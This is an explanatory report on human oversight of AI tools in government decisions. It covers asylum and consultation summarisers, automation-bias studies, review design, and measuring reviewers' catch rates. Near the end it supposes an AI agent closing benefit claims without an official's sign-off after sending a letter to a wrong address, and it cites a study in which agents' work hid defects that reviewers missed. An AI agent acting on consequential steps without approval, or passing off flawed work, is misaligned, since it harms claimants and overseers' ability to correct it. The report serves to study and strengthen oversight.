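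The figure for users' confidence is also less reliable than it looks, because only 26 people answered the survey. Six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries, and 11 thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summary contained no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out of the pilot version to keep it simple, which made every claim slower to check.

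The Home Office's AI summary tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 45 of them, or 22 per cent. They then rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged the first time, and failed 30. By that second count, about 15 per cent of the 203 summaries were unfit for use.

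Error rates may have been higher after the rollout than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the two checks applied different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. After the rollout, according to the Home Office's description of its marking form, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or less for factual consistency. The form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A specialist might judge a summary useless if the gap were large enough, but Ms Moran's, which is factually consistent and gives a good general idea of her case, could well pass.

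The bigger change is that specialists now check a much smaller share of the summaries. In the pilot, a specialist approved every summary before an official received it. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced between April and July, but Open Rights Group estimates from the department's caseload that specialists checked about 0.3 per cent of them. On that estimate, almost every summary now reaches the official unchecked, and she has to find any errors herself.

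What an official must do with an AI-written summary is not entirely clear. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a web page that reproduces his answer. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, object that officials do not have to verify the AI outputs against the original material. Both statements can be true, because an official may read the whole transcript without ever comparing it with the summary. She could then remember the summary's version of a point even though the transcript differs.

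Illingworth doubts that officials can read everything and still save 23 minutes, because the Home Office measured that saving in the time they took to review transcripts. He argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that officials read it instead of the transcript. He goes slightly too far, since people do read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and some officials in the pilot said the summary helped them in this way. But a third of the reading time is a lot to save just by knowing the outline, and the published evaluation does not measure how much of each transcript officials read.

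Other ways of finding errors are limited. Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Asylum seekers are the most likely to notice a missing fact, but they cannot point it out because they cannot see the summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI in their case.

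Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion, published in March 2026, which concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, the lawyers stress that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". They think the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions. However, the opinion is a campaign group's legal advice, and October's coverage of the dispute mentions no court ruling on the tools. The inspector of borders and immigration may examine them next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that nobody can use the tools in isolation.

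### Tools that sort consultation responses

Governments also use models to summarise responses to public consultations on policy. A department may receive thousands of written responses, and ministers usually see a list of themes with a count beside each. The British government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult that proposes the themes and assigns each response to one or more of them. Policy staff edit the list, and reviewers can then correct the assignments.

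*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Reviewers left the assigned themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. The reviewers' corrections hardly changed the order of the most common themes. Reviewers took a median of only 23 seconds per response, but many responses were just a sentence or two long.

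The tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Reviewers added a missing theme 1,671 times and removed a wrong one 763 times. They also marked 14 per cent of responses "Other", often because a response contained a reason that was not on the list. In about a third of those cases, the tool had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of the "Other" labels were the reviewers' own mistakes. Still, a minister who saw the uncorrected counts would have believed that some people gave no reason when they had given an unusual one.

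The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a later, larger test, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits and support for work. Reviewers changed nothing in 73 per cent of the responses checked by only one person, and they again added themes almost three times as often as they removed them. "None of the above" fell to 4.5 per cent, which suggests that the list of themes was more complete.

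The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool did at least as well as people, because its F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers scored only 0.710 against each other. But all the reviewers began with the tool's answer on the screen, so a reviewer who clicked through without reading would give the tool a perfect score. Reviewers who make changes will often still end up closer to the tool's answer than to one another, even if that answer was poor. For example, if the tool assigns themes A and B to a response, and one reviewer adds C while another adds D, each reviewer has an F1 score of 0.8 against the tool but only 0.67 against the other reviewer.

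The Department for Transport avoided this problem in half of its tests. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that people and a similar tool first analysed the same responses separately. In live consultations, staff instead began with the tool's output and corrected it after reading a random sample of responses.

| | People worked separately | People corrected the tool's output |
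| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department warns that the live results carry a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of test mostly used different consultations and the department improved the tool between some of them. In the one consultation used in both, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. The tool found between 64 and 82 per cent of the themes on three questions when people worked separately, and 84 per cent across 19 questions when they started from its list.

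An office that measures a summary's quality by counting the corrections staff make will tend to overestimate it. A fairer test is to have someone list the important points in the file before seeing the summary.

Consultations can also tolerate errors that casework cannot. If the tool misfiles fifty of two thousand responses, the most common theme will probably stay the same. But the decision on Ms Moran's grant depends on half a sentence, so a single error there could change it.

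### A procedure for checking a summary

These results suggest a procedure for an official who has a summary and cannot read the whole file in every case.

1. Before opening the summary, she lists what the law requires her to consider.
2. She traces each material claim in the summary to the passage that supports it.
3. She searches the file for anything that would count against the conclusion she is inclined to reach.
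4. In a sample of cases, a second person reads the full file.

The official has to write the list before reading the summary, because otherwise the summary will influence what she considers important. In Ms Moran's case, the list would include how often she can manage the stairs, what help she needs, and whether her condition changes from day to day. The official then looks for each item in the summary. If it contains nothing about change from day to day, she has found a gap before reading any of the evidence. She cannot yet tell whether the file also lacks this information, but she knows to look for it. One list can be used for every claim under the same grant rules, so writing it adds little work.

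A claim is material if the decision might be different without it. To trace one, the official opens the original document and reads at least the sentences on either side of the passage. For "climbed the stairs unaided", she would turn to page 41 and find the rest of the therapist's sentence. Tracing catches inventions, wrong attributions and most overgeneralisations. It catches an omission only by luck, when the missing words are next to something the model kept. If the therapist had described the bad days on page 44 instead, the official could have confirmed every claim in the summary and still wrongly refused the grant.

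So she needs to search for contrary evidence. If she is inclined to refuse, she looks for facts that would entitle Ms Moran to the grant. She can search for "stairs", "bad days", "unable", "help" and "falls", then read the passages around each result. If she is inclined to approve, she looks for facts that would rule the claim out. Word searches miss scanned letters, handwriting and unexpected wording, so she has to look through such pages by eye. She should also read the conclusion of each professional report and Ms Moran's full statement.

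The official can ask a model to help with this search by quoting every passage about how Ms Moran's mobility varies, with page numbers. The official can then check each quotation in seconds. But the model may miss the passage that matters, and an empty result looks the same whether or not the passage exists. The model's list is a useful addition to the official's own search but a poor replacement for it.

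The second reader tells the office how often the first three steps fail. Before seeing the summary or the draft decision, she should read the file and write down the facts she thinks are decisive. Someone then compares her notes with the summary. The office should choose the cases at random, because staff would tend to send her the ones that already worry them. The Home Office's checks show why the standard for passing a summary matters too. If a summary can pass despite omitting a decisive fact, the failure rate will reveal little about omissions.

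Small samples give limited reassurance. If the second reader finds no decisive omission in 60 random files, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, or 500 claims a year in an office that decides 10,000.

### What the checking costs

In an illustrative case, an official needs two minutes to read each page of a 120-page file. The summary contains 40 material claims with page references, and she also reads a random fifth of the file to look for anything the model left out.

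| Task | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Read the summary | 10 |
| Trace 40 claims, at a minute and a half each | 60 |
| Read 24 random pages | 48 |
| Total with checks | 118 |
| Read the whole file instead | 240 |

The summary appears to save 230 minutes, but checking it reduces the saving by almost half, to 122 minutes. A department that plans for ten minutes per file has not allowed time for these checks.

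Reading random pages is also a poor use of 48 minutes. If the decisive passage is on a single page, the official has only a 20 per cent chance of reading it. If the same fact appears on three pages, her chance of reading at least one of them is still only about 49 per cent. She would do better to use the time to read 24 pages found by searching for contrary evidence. Her chance of success would then depend on how well she searches, so it can't be calculated, but she would at least be reading the pages where the fact is likely to be.

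Random reading works much better for consultations because their main themes recur by definition, whereas a therapist may mention a patient's bad days only once. If 3 per cent of all responses contain a theme, someone who reads 100 random responses has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The Department for Transport's staff used random samples to look for missing main themes.

Page references greatly affect how long checking takes. If the summary had none and the official needed four minutes to find the source of each claim, tracing would take 160 minutes. Reading the summary and doing 48 minutes of further reading would bring the total to 218 minutes, only 22 fewer than reading the whole file. An office that buys a summarising tool should therefore insist on page or paragraph references and test whether they lead to the right place.

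If the second reader spends 240 minutes on one file in every twenty, she adds an average of only 12 minutes per file across the office.

The Home Office's officials have less time for checking than in this example. They saved an average of 23 minutes per transcript, and tracing 16 claims at a minute and a half each would use up all of it. If they already read every transcript in full, as the minister says they must, they can compare it with the summary as they read, and checking adds far less time. The summary then mostly helps them find their way around the transcript.

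If a file is short, the official should read it instead of following a procedure to check the summary. At the same reading speed, a twenty-page file takes 40 minutes to read. Tracing twenty claims from its summary would take 30, and she would still have to look for anything the summary left out.

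## Arranging the review so that an official can disagree

A caseworker who finds the half-sentence missing from Ms Moran's summary may still approve the refusal if she has run out of time, or if her manager wants a written explanation whenever she departs from the software. Before any file arrives, managers have made most of the choices that affect whether she can disagree. They decide who reviews, what the reviewer may change, what she sees and when, how long she has, and how much trouble disagreement causes her.

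### Choosing reviewers who know something the model does not

Reviewers can catch some of a model's errors and still make its results worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging answers from an AI with more knowledge of the subject than they had. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

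In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early language model. When the researchers asked the model the same questions directly, it answered exactly one of each person's four questions incorrectly. Participants answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

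The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up right in 72 of them (37.5 per cent), though in 20 of those 72 the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. Since participants were right in 71 per cent of cases overall, the published figures imply that they ended up wrong in about 18 per cent of the cases where the model's direct answer was right. Those cases were three times as common, so participants lost about 100 correct answers and gained 72.

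Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. They concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but that adding a person typically made the results worse when the AI was better.

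A grant office should therefore choose reviewers for what they know independently of the model. The senior official at her desk has the most authority but the least such knowledge. Someone who has telephoned Ms Moran, or has spent years assessing people with fluctuating conditions, has a reason to doubt "climbed the stairs unaided".

### Giving them power over the outcome

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) advises American benefits agencies on human oversight. It asks whether staff can overrule a system entirely or only adjust its result by a certain margin. If a grant requires 50 points, for example, and an officer may add at most five to the model's score, he cannot award it to an applicant who scores 31, although a log would record any points he added as a use of his discretion.

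Giving officials full authority to reject a model's advice does not guarantee better decisions. American judges can reject the recommendations of pretrial risk tools. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently used this power to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. Judges were also often harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

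Letting reviewers change a result on any grounds seems better than giving them a closed list, which would exclude the unusual cases that most need a person. The office can ask reviewers to identify the evidence that led them to make the change. If a reviewer cites a therapist's report, her manager can check it, whereas "applicant not credible" may only record a prejudice.

### What they see, and when

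Explanations are probably the most popular remedy for uncritical review, but the evidence that they work is poor. Green reports experiments in which explanations did not help people use a model's predictions, and others in which they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In one, trust rose even though the explanations were unrelated to how the model worked. In another experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Explanations did not sway the Dutch police officers described earlier either.

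A page reference, such as a link to page 41, directs the reviewer to evidence that could prove the model wrong, whereas an explanation such as "mobility contributed 12 points to this score" only describes the model. The court assistant tested in Los Angeles gave references of this kind, although the experiment did not isolate their effect.

Another remedy is to have reviewers form a view before they see the model's. Green calls this promising and cites two experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the results. It may not be enough for reviewers who know little about the subject. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment answered before consulting the model, and they still deferred to it, raising the probability they assigned to its answer from 53 to 81 per cent on average. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether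 answering first helped a little.

The remedy also takes time. An officer can quickly check whether a medical certificate has expired before seeing the model's answer. Ms Moran's caseworker does not have time to review sixty pages this way, but she could read the therapist's report first and note her provisional view on the stairs question. The software should keep the original note so that she cannot quietly revise it to match the summary.

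Recchia and colleagues also tested prompts for reflection. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, a later model that was also right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4.

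| What participants had | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation with GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| The same, after reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with research questions written by GPT-4 | 73% |
| For comparison, accepting the model's answer every time | 75% |

Neither remedy produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy. But participants who read the arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 74 per cent sure that the model was right, compared with 83 per cent without the arguments. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. An office that fears wrong refusals much more than wrong grants might reasonably try showing caseworkers the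 strongest argument for each outcome.

The research questions failed more clearly. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its questions would probably steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet the first 67 people to finish scored 72 per cent with the questions and 74 per cent without them. With or without the questions, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, probably because they were looking mostly for confirmation.

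These participants were not officials, and both models are long out of date. Newer models would score higher on the same questions, but a caseworker who relies on a model to tell her what to check still risks missing what the model misses.

Training and financial incentives have not solved the problem either. According to a review cited by Green, training reduces some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and neither do explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in the first experiment a tutorial on cross-examining the model, and told half of them that good questioning could earn a £6 bonus. The bonus made no significant difference.

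Showing how uncertain the model is could help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Recchia and colleagues list this among the remedies other researchers have proposed for confirmation bias. Their own participants received only a general warning that the model was sometimes wrong, which gave them no way to tell which answers to doubt. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a similar warning in *State v. Loomis*, when it let judges use a risk score in sentencing if the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that this gave judges conflicting advice, because the court had also praised such scores as reliable.

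A confidence figure for each output would be more useful if the office had compared the figures with the errors in its own files. But for a summary, the figure usually covers only the statements the model included. The model could be 99 per cent confident that Ms Moran climbed the stairs during the visit, and be right, while the reader learned nothing about the other days.

### How long they have

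Extra time does help. In the second experiment, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. But some of that time also made them surer of wrong answers, so an office should reserve the extra time for the search for contrary evidence described earlier.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies not to reward staff for speed, and to count the cost of oversight before buying a system. They expect that cost to offset some of the savings the agency hoped for. Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes in the office where one officer now approves 60 claims an hour. He could then review 35 claims in a seven-hour day, and the office would need twelve officers to review the 420 he now approves. If it has only one, it must decide what to do with the other 385 claims, because he won't have time to review them properly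 even if he is told to be vigilant.

### What it costs them to disagree

Software can allow officials to disagree with a recommendation and still make it easier to agree. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement, including steps towards their removal from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained the training materials and filed a complaint. According to that complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), officials must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) had described the same arrangement, and added that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

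The Home Office denies that it pushes staff towards either answer. The ICO quotes its explanation that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even without targets, a busy official may choose the option that requires less typing. The training materials show the difference in effort, but measuring how much it matters would require comparing decisions under both designs. IPIC applies fixed rules and does not use machine learning, so the lesson concerns screen design and would apply equally to a language model's recommendations.

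Polish job centres had a similar arrangement between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, clerks interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total placed each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of unemployed people fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third.

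Clerks could change a profile in theory, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded each change and that clerks were expected to type a justification. After being warned that the ministry would check, they rarely changed profiles.

In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to *Poland*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Centres with these views are unlikely to have left the system's results alone because they thought them accurate. Fear of the ministry's checks is a more plausible reason, though clerks may also have had no better information with which to replace a profile.

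Officials sometimes reject a model's output even when doing so takes extra effort. The call screeners in Allegheny County went to a supervisor to reject wrong risk scores, probably because they had their own reasons to doubt the scores. A clerk who has only a form and a score has less reason to object.

A small difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation adds up. Suppose the officer with 420 claims a day needs four extra minutes to explain each rejection. If he rejected 5 per cent of the recommendations, he would spend 84 minutes a day, a fifth of his working time, on explanations. Each explanation would take the time he needs for four other claims, and his manager would see only that he had fallen behind.

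An office would do better to ask officials for the same short entry whether they accept or reject the model's advice, such as the page of the file that best supports the decision, than to remove the requirement to give reasons, because claimants and managers need that evidence. If "accept" came with a free text box, officials would soon just write "agreed". Managers should also reduce officials' caseloads to allow for the time spent on explanations, and should review a random sample of acceptances as closely as they review rejections.

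### Ben Green's case against relying on review

All of these arrangements assume that a well-supported official can supervise a model. Green disputes this. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. He concludes that almost all the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask.

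Part of his explanation is that the job is badly conceived. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the model's bad predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Police officers in London, for instance, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

Green also objects that the promise of review makes flawed tools seem respectable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. This way, an agency can take credit for the model's accuracy and leave its staff to answer for the errors. The objection would stand even if reviewers were excellent. Green thinks some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, are unjust however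 accurate they are, and that better review would only make them harder to oppose.

He proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it. They would first have to show that its use is acceptable at all, then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is for that task. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. The agency can rely mostly on a trustworthy tool when the decision needs little discretion. In other cases, it should use the tool only so far as research shows that it improves people's decisions.

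That research would begin with lay people in a laboratory and continue with practitioners, whom the agency would keep monitoring after the launch. The agency would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the tool came into use. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests using the existing procedure for proposing a regulation and inviting public comments.

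Under this proposal, the grant office could probably automate its check for expired certificates. To use the summarising tool, it would have to show that caseworkers reach better decisions with the summaries than without them, and nobody in Ms Moran's office has tried to find out whether they do.

Green's doubts about human ability apply more strongly to predictions than to summaries. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but a caseworker with a page reference can check in a minute whether a therapist wrote a particular sentence, though omissions are harder to find. Green also acknowledges the more encouraging result from Allegheny County. So his evidence justifies requiring an office to show that its reviewers can do the job, but it does not prove that human review always fails.

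### What a reviewer can do that an approval process cannot

A council that approves a tool for thousands of future cases cannot know which will be unusual. If the summaries omit a decisive fact in 1 per cent of files, an office with 10,000 claims a year will have 100 defective summaries. The council might reasonably accept that rate, but somebody still has to deal with the 100 claimants. A person can also notice something the designers never anticipated, such as a therapist's visit during a short course of steroids.

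Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban rely partly on this argument when they say that human oversight supplies context that a system lacks. They also say that oversight improves outcomes, but for this they cite Green's article, which concludes that it generally does not. Their narrower claim about context is easier to defend, as long as the reviewer has time to find the context and permission to use it.

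Individual review also gives the claimant someone to address. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that Americans who lose a public benefit are generally entitled to reasons and to a hearing before a human officer. A claimant can tell that officer why managing the stairs on one good day proves little, and can see whether he has understood. This exchange has some value even if the officer is no more accurate than the model, because he, unlike the model, can be required to answer her.

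But hearing officers often defer to the algorithm too, and many claimants have no lawyer. Green adds that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed. The person who hears a complaint should therefore read the file without the summary, and should not be the caseworker whose recommendation is being challenged.

Claimants can also help before anyone decides. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that recipients are better placed than staff to spot a wrongly matched record, because they know when a record is not theirs. The office could likewise send Ms Moran the one-page summary and ask what it leaves out. She would notice the missing half-sentence. Some claimants will be too ill to reply or unable to read the letter, so the office must not treat silence as agreement.

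Better review and prior approval are partly compatible, since Green himself does not want to abolish human oversight and would test it before relying on it. An office that cannot afford both everywhere should still test the tool before buying it, then assign its reviewers mainly to refusals and cases with conflicting evidence. If the tests show that reviewers miss the errors that matter, the office should stop using the tool for those decisions.

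### When a department says it has no staff to review

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He said that cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it, and he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

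Rojas would give agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, minimal privileges and a minimal role. The department would also need a sound framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks, a protected zone within them and continuous monitoring. He called for regulation as well, and compared AI with railways and nuclear energy.

Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop and said that AI poses a real threat to security. He said that if you give a gun to a child, "you are still responsible for the consequences".

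The shortage Rojas describes is a good reason to doubt any oversight plan that depends on staff the department does not have. It is a weaker reason to let the tools make more decisions, because claimants need accurate decisions whatever the department's budget. Delay harms claimants too, so a department with a backlog might automatically approve the clearest claims and save its reviewers for possible refusals. If it cannot review those either, it should treat any refusals as automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards for such decisions, instead of listing an overworked official as the human in the loop.

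Rojas and Phogat were talking mainly about security. Limited privileges can stop an agent from opening a database it does not need, but the agent can still misread a medical report it is allowed to open.

### Agents that never stop for a signature

An official must accept or reject a recommendation before it takes effect, but an AI agent may act without waiting for approval. In the grant office, an agent could read new claims, write to doctors, chase missing forms, arrange home visits and close claims when nobody replies. If it took 30 steps on each of 10,000 claims a year, officials would have 300,000 steps to approve. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, roughly the working year of three people, and each of them would be approving steps as quickly as the officer who approves 60 claims an hour.

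Reviewing only the final result would take much less time but could miss earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent sends a request for evidence to Ms Moran's old address, gets no answer and recommends closing her claim for failure to cooperate. The official would see an accurate statement that she did not reply, and would have no reason to disagree unless the screen also showed where the letter was sent.

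The office therefore has to decide in advance where the agent must stop. It could let the agent request documents and propose appointments, which staff can easily correct, but require an official to act before it closes a claim, suspends a payment or sends a refusal. Before acting, the official should see the agent's earlier steps, including failed ones, and be able to reopen them. Someone also needs the authority to halt the agent altogether, and a plan for any claims left half-finished.

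Continuous monitoring, which Rojas recommends, can show that the agent closed four times as many claims this week as last, but would miss a single wrong address.

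## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An office may choose knowledgeable reviewers, give them enough time and make it easy for them to disagree, yet still not know whether they find the model's mistakes. It has to test them to find out, because published research can't provide the answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, observes that most experiments on oversight have used artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

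### Why the override rate proves little

Most managers start with the override rate, the share of all model outputs that reviewers change or reject, because software can count it automatically. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about how independently the officers judged, but those questions can't be answered from the figure.

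Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations on grant claims, and 50 are wrong. Reviewer A reverses 40 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 10 were right. Reviewer B also reverses 40, but picks them at random without reading the files. Because 5% of the recommendations are wrong, B can expect to correct 2 errors and introduce 38 new ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
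| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations reversed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Good recommendations reversed | 10 of 950 | 38 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | 86 | 50 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but A removes two-fifths of the errors while B adds 36 new ones, so claimants would be better off without B's review.

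The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer can have caught. An officer who follows 4,190 of 4,200 recommendations has rejected ten. If the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 210 of those recommendations were wrong, and the officer corrected fewer than one in twenty of them. If it is wrong only once in a thousand cases, the officer may have caught every error. So a very low override rate can show that review is failing, but only if the office knows roughly how often its model is wrong.

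### Measuring whether a reviewer can tell right from wrong

A and B also differ on two other rates. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, is 60 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B. The false reversal rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer changes, is about 1.1 per cent for A (10 of 950) and 4 per cent for B (38 of 950).

Both rates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people searching for something hard to find. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, the signal is a prohibited item, and a screener can find it, miss it, or stop a harmless bag. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems the same way. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because of a poor interface, too little time or inadequate training.

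The theory combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false reversal rate)

Here z converts a rate to a standard normal score, the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A's catch rate of 60 per cent becomes 0.25 and her false reversal rate becomes −2.31, so her d′ is about 2.6. Both of B's rates become −1.75, so his d′ is 0, the score of someone who cannot tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

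Sensitivity (d′) is useful because a reviewer can raise her catch rate simply by objecting more often. Suppose A becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, so her d′ stays the same. If her false reversal rate rises to 5 per cent, her catch rate rises to about 82 per cent. She now corrects 41 of the 50 errors but wrongly reverses about 48 good recommendations. The office ends up with about 57 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her.

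A high d′ doesn't guarantee good results, and d′ can change when people become more or less suspicious. An office should report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside d′.

### When review does more harm than good

A reviewer can correct wrong recommendations but can also reverse good ones, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when she makes more corrections than mistaken reversals.

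This break-even point depends on the model's accuracy. When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, there are 19 correct ones for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false reversal rate. A's is 57 times as high. When 1 per cent are wrong, the catch rate must be more than 99 times as high, and A falls short. At the same rates, in 1,000 recommendations she would correct 6 of the 10 errors but reverse about 10 correct recommendations, leaving 14 errors. She reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 1.7 per cent of cases.

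An office that buys a better model has to test its reviewers again, because reviewers who improved the old model's results may make the new model's results worse.

This calculation treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. An office that considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as a wrong grant could accept up to three wrongly granted claims for every wrong refusal its reviewers correct. It should set that ratio before seeing any results.

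### Logs of time and files opened

To calculate these rates, an office needs to know which recommendations were wrong. The easiest test avoids this by measuring activity instead, using software to record how long a reviewer spent on each case and which documents she opened.

A log can prove that a review did not happen. If Ms Moran's caseworker never opened the therapist's report, she cannot have compared it with the summary. But if the log shows that she had page 41 on her screen for two minutes, she may still not have read it.

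Reviewers may check a model's work carefully and still miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked what 36 people did and where they looked while completing programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, did not produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence when they had it. In a log, much of this would have looked like diligent checking. A caseworker makes a similar mistake if she opens page 41, confirms that Ms Moran climbed the stairs and stops reading before the end of the sentence.

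Review time is equally hard to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager could therefore mistake the shorter review time for worse work, or the greater confidence for better work.

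Logs are also the easiest test to game. If an office requires five minutes per file, officers can open each file and answer their email until the time is up. Logs work best for finding cases in which nobody could have reviewed the file properly.

### Deciding a sample again without the advice

In the second test, another official uses the original files to decide a random sample of claims, without seeing the model's output or the first official's decision. The EDPS describes this as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second official checks the first one's decision, as the senior official did with Ms Moran's refusal, and can easily repeat its mistakes.

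The test shows how often decisions made with AI advice differ from decisions made without it. Some difference is normal, because careful officials disagree about difficult claims. A difference in 24 of 200 claims would be alarming if two officials working without AI usually differed in 4, but not if they usually differed in 20. A third official should also decide some of the same claims without the advice, to show how much disagreement to expect. Where the decisions differ, a small panel should work out the right answer without knowing which official used the model.

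The office needs the panel because an independent human decision can be wrong too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, although the researchers required a more complete record than a clinical note needs in order to be useful.

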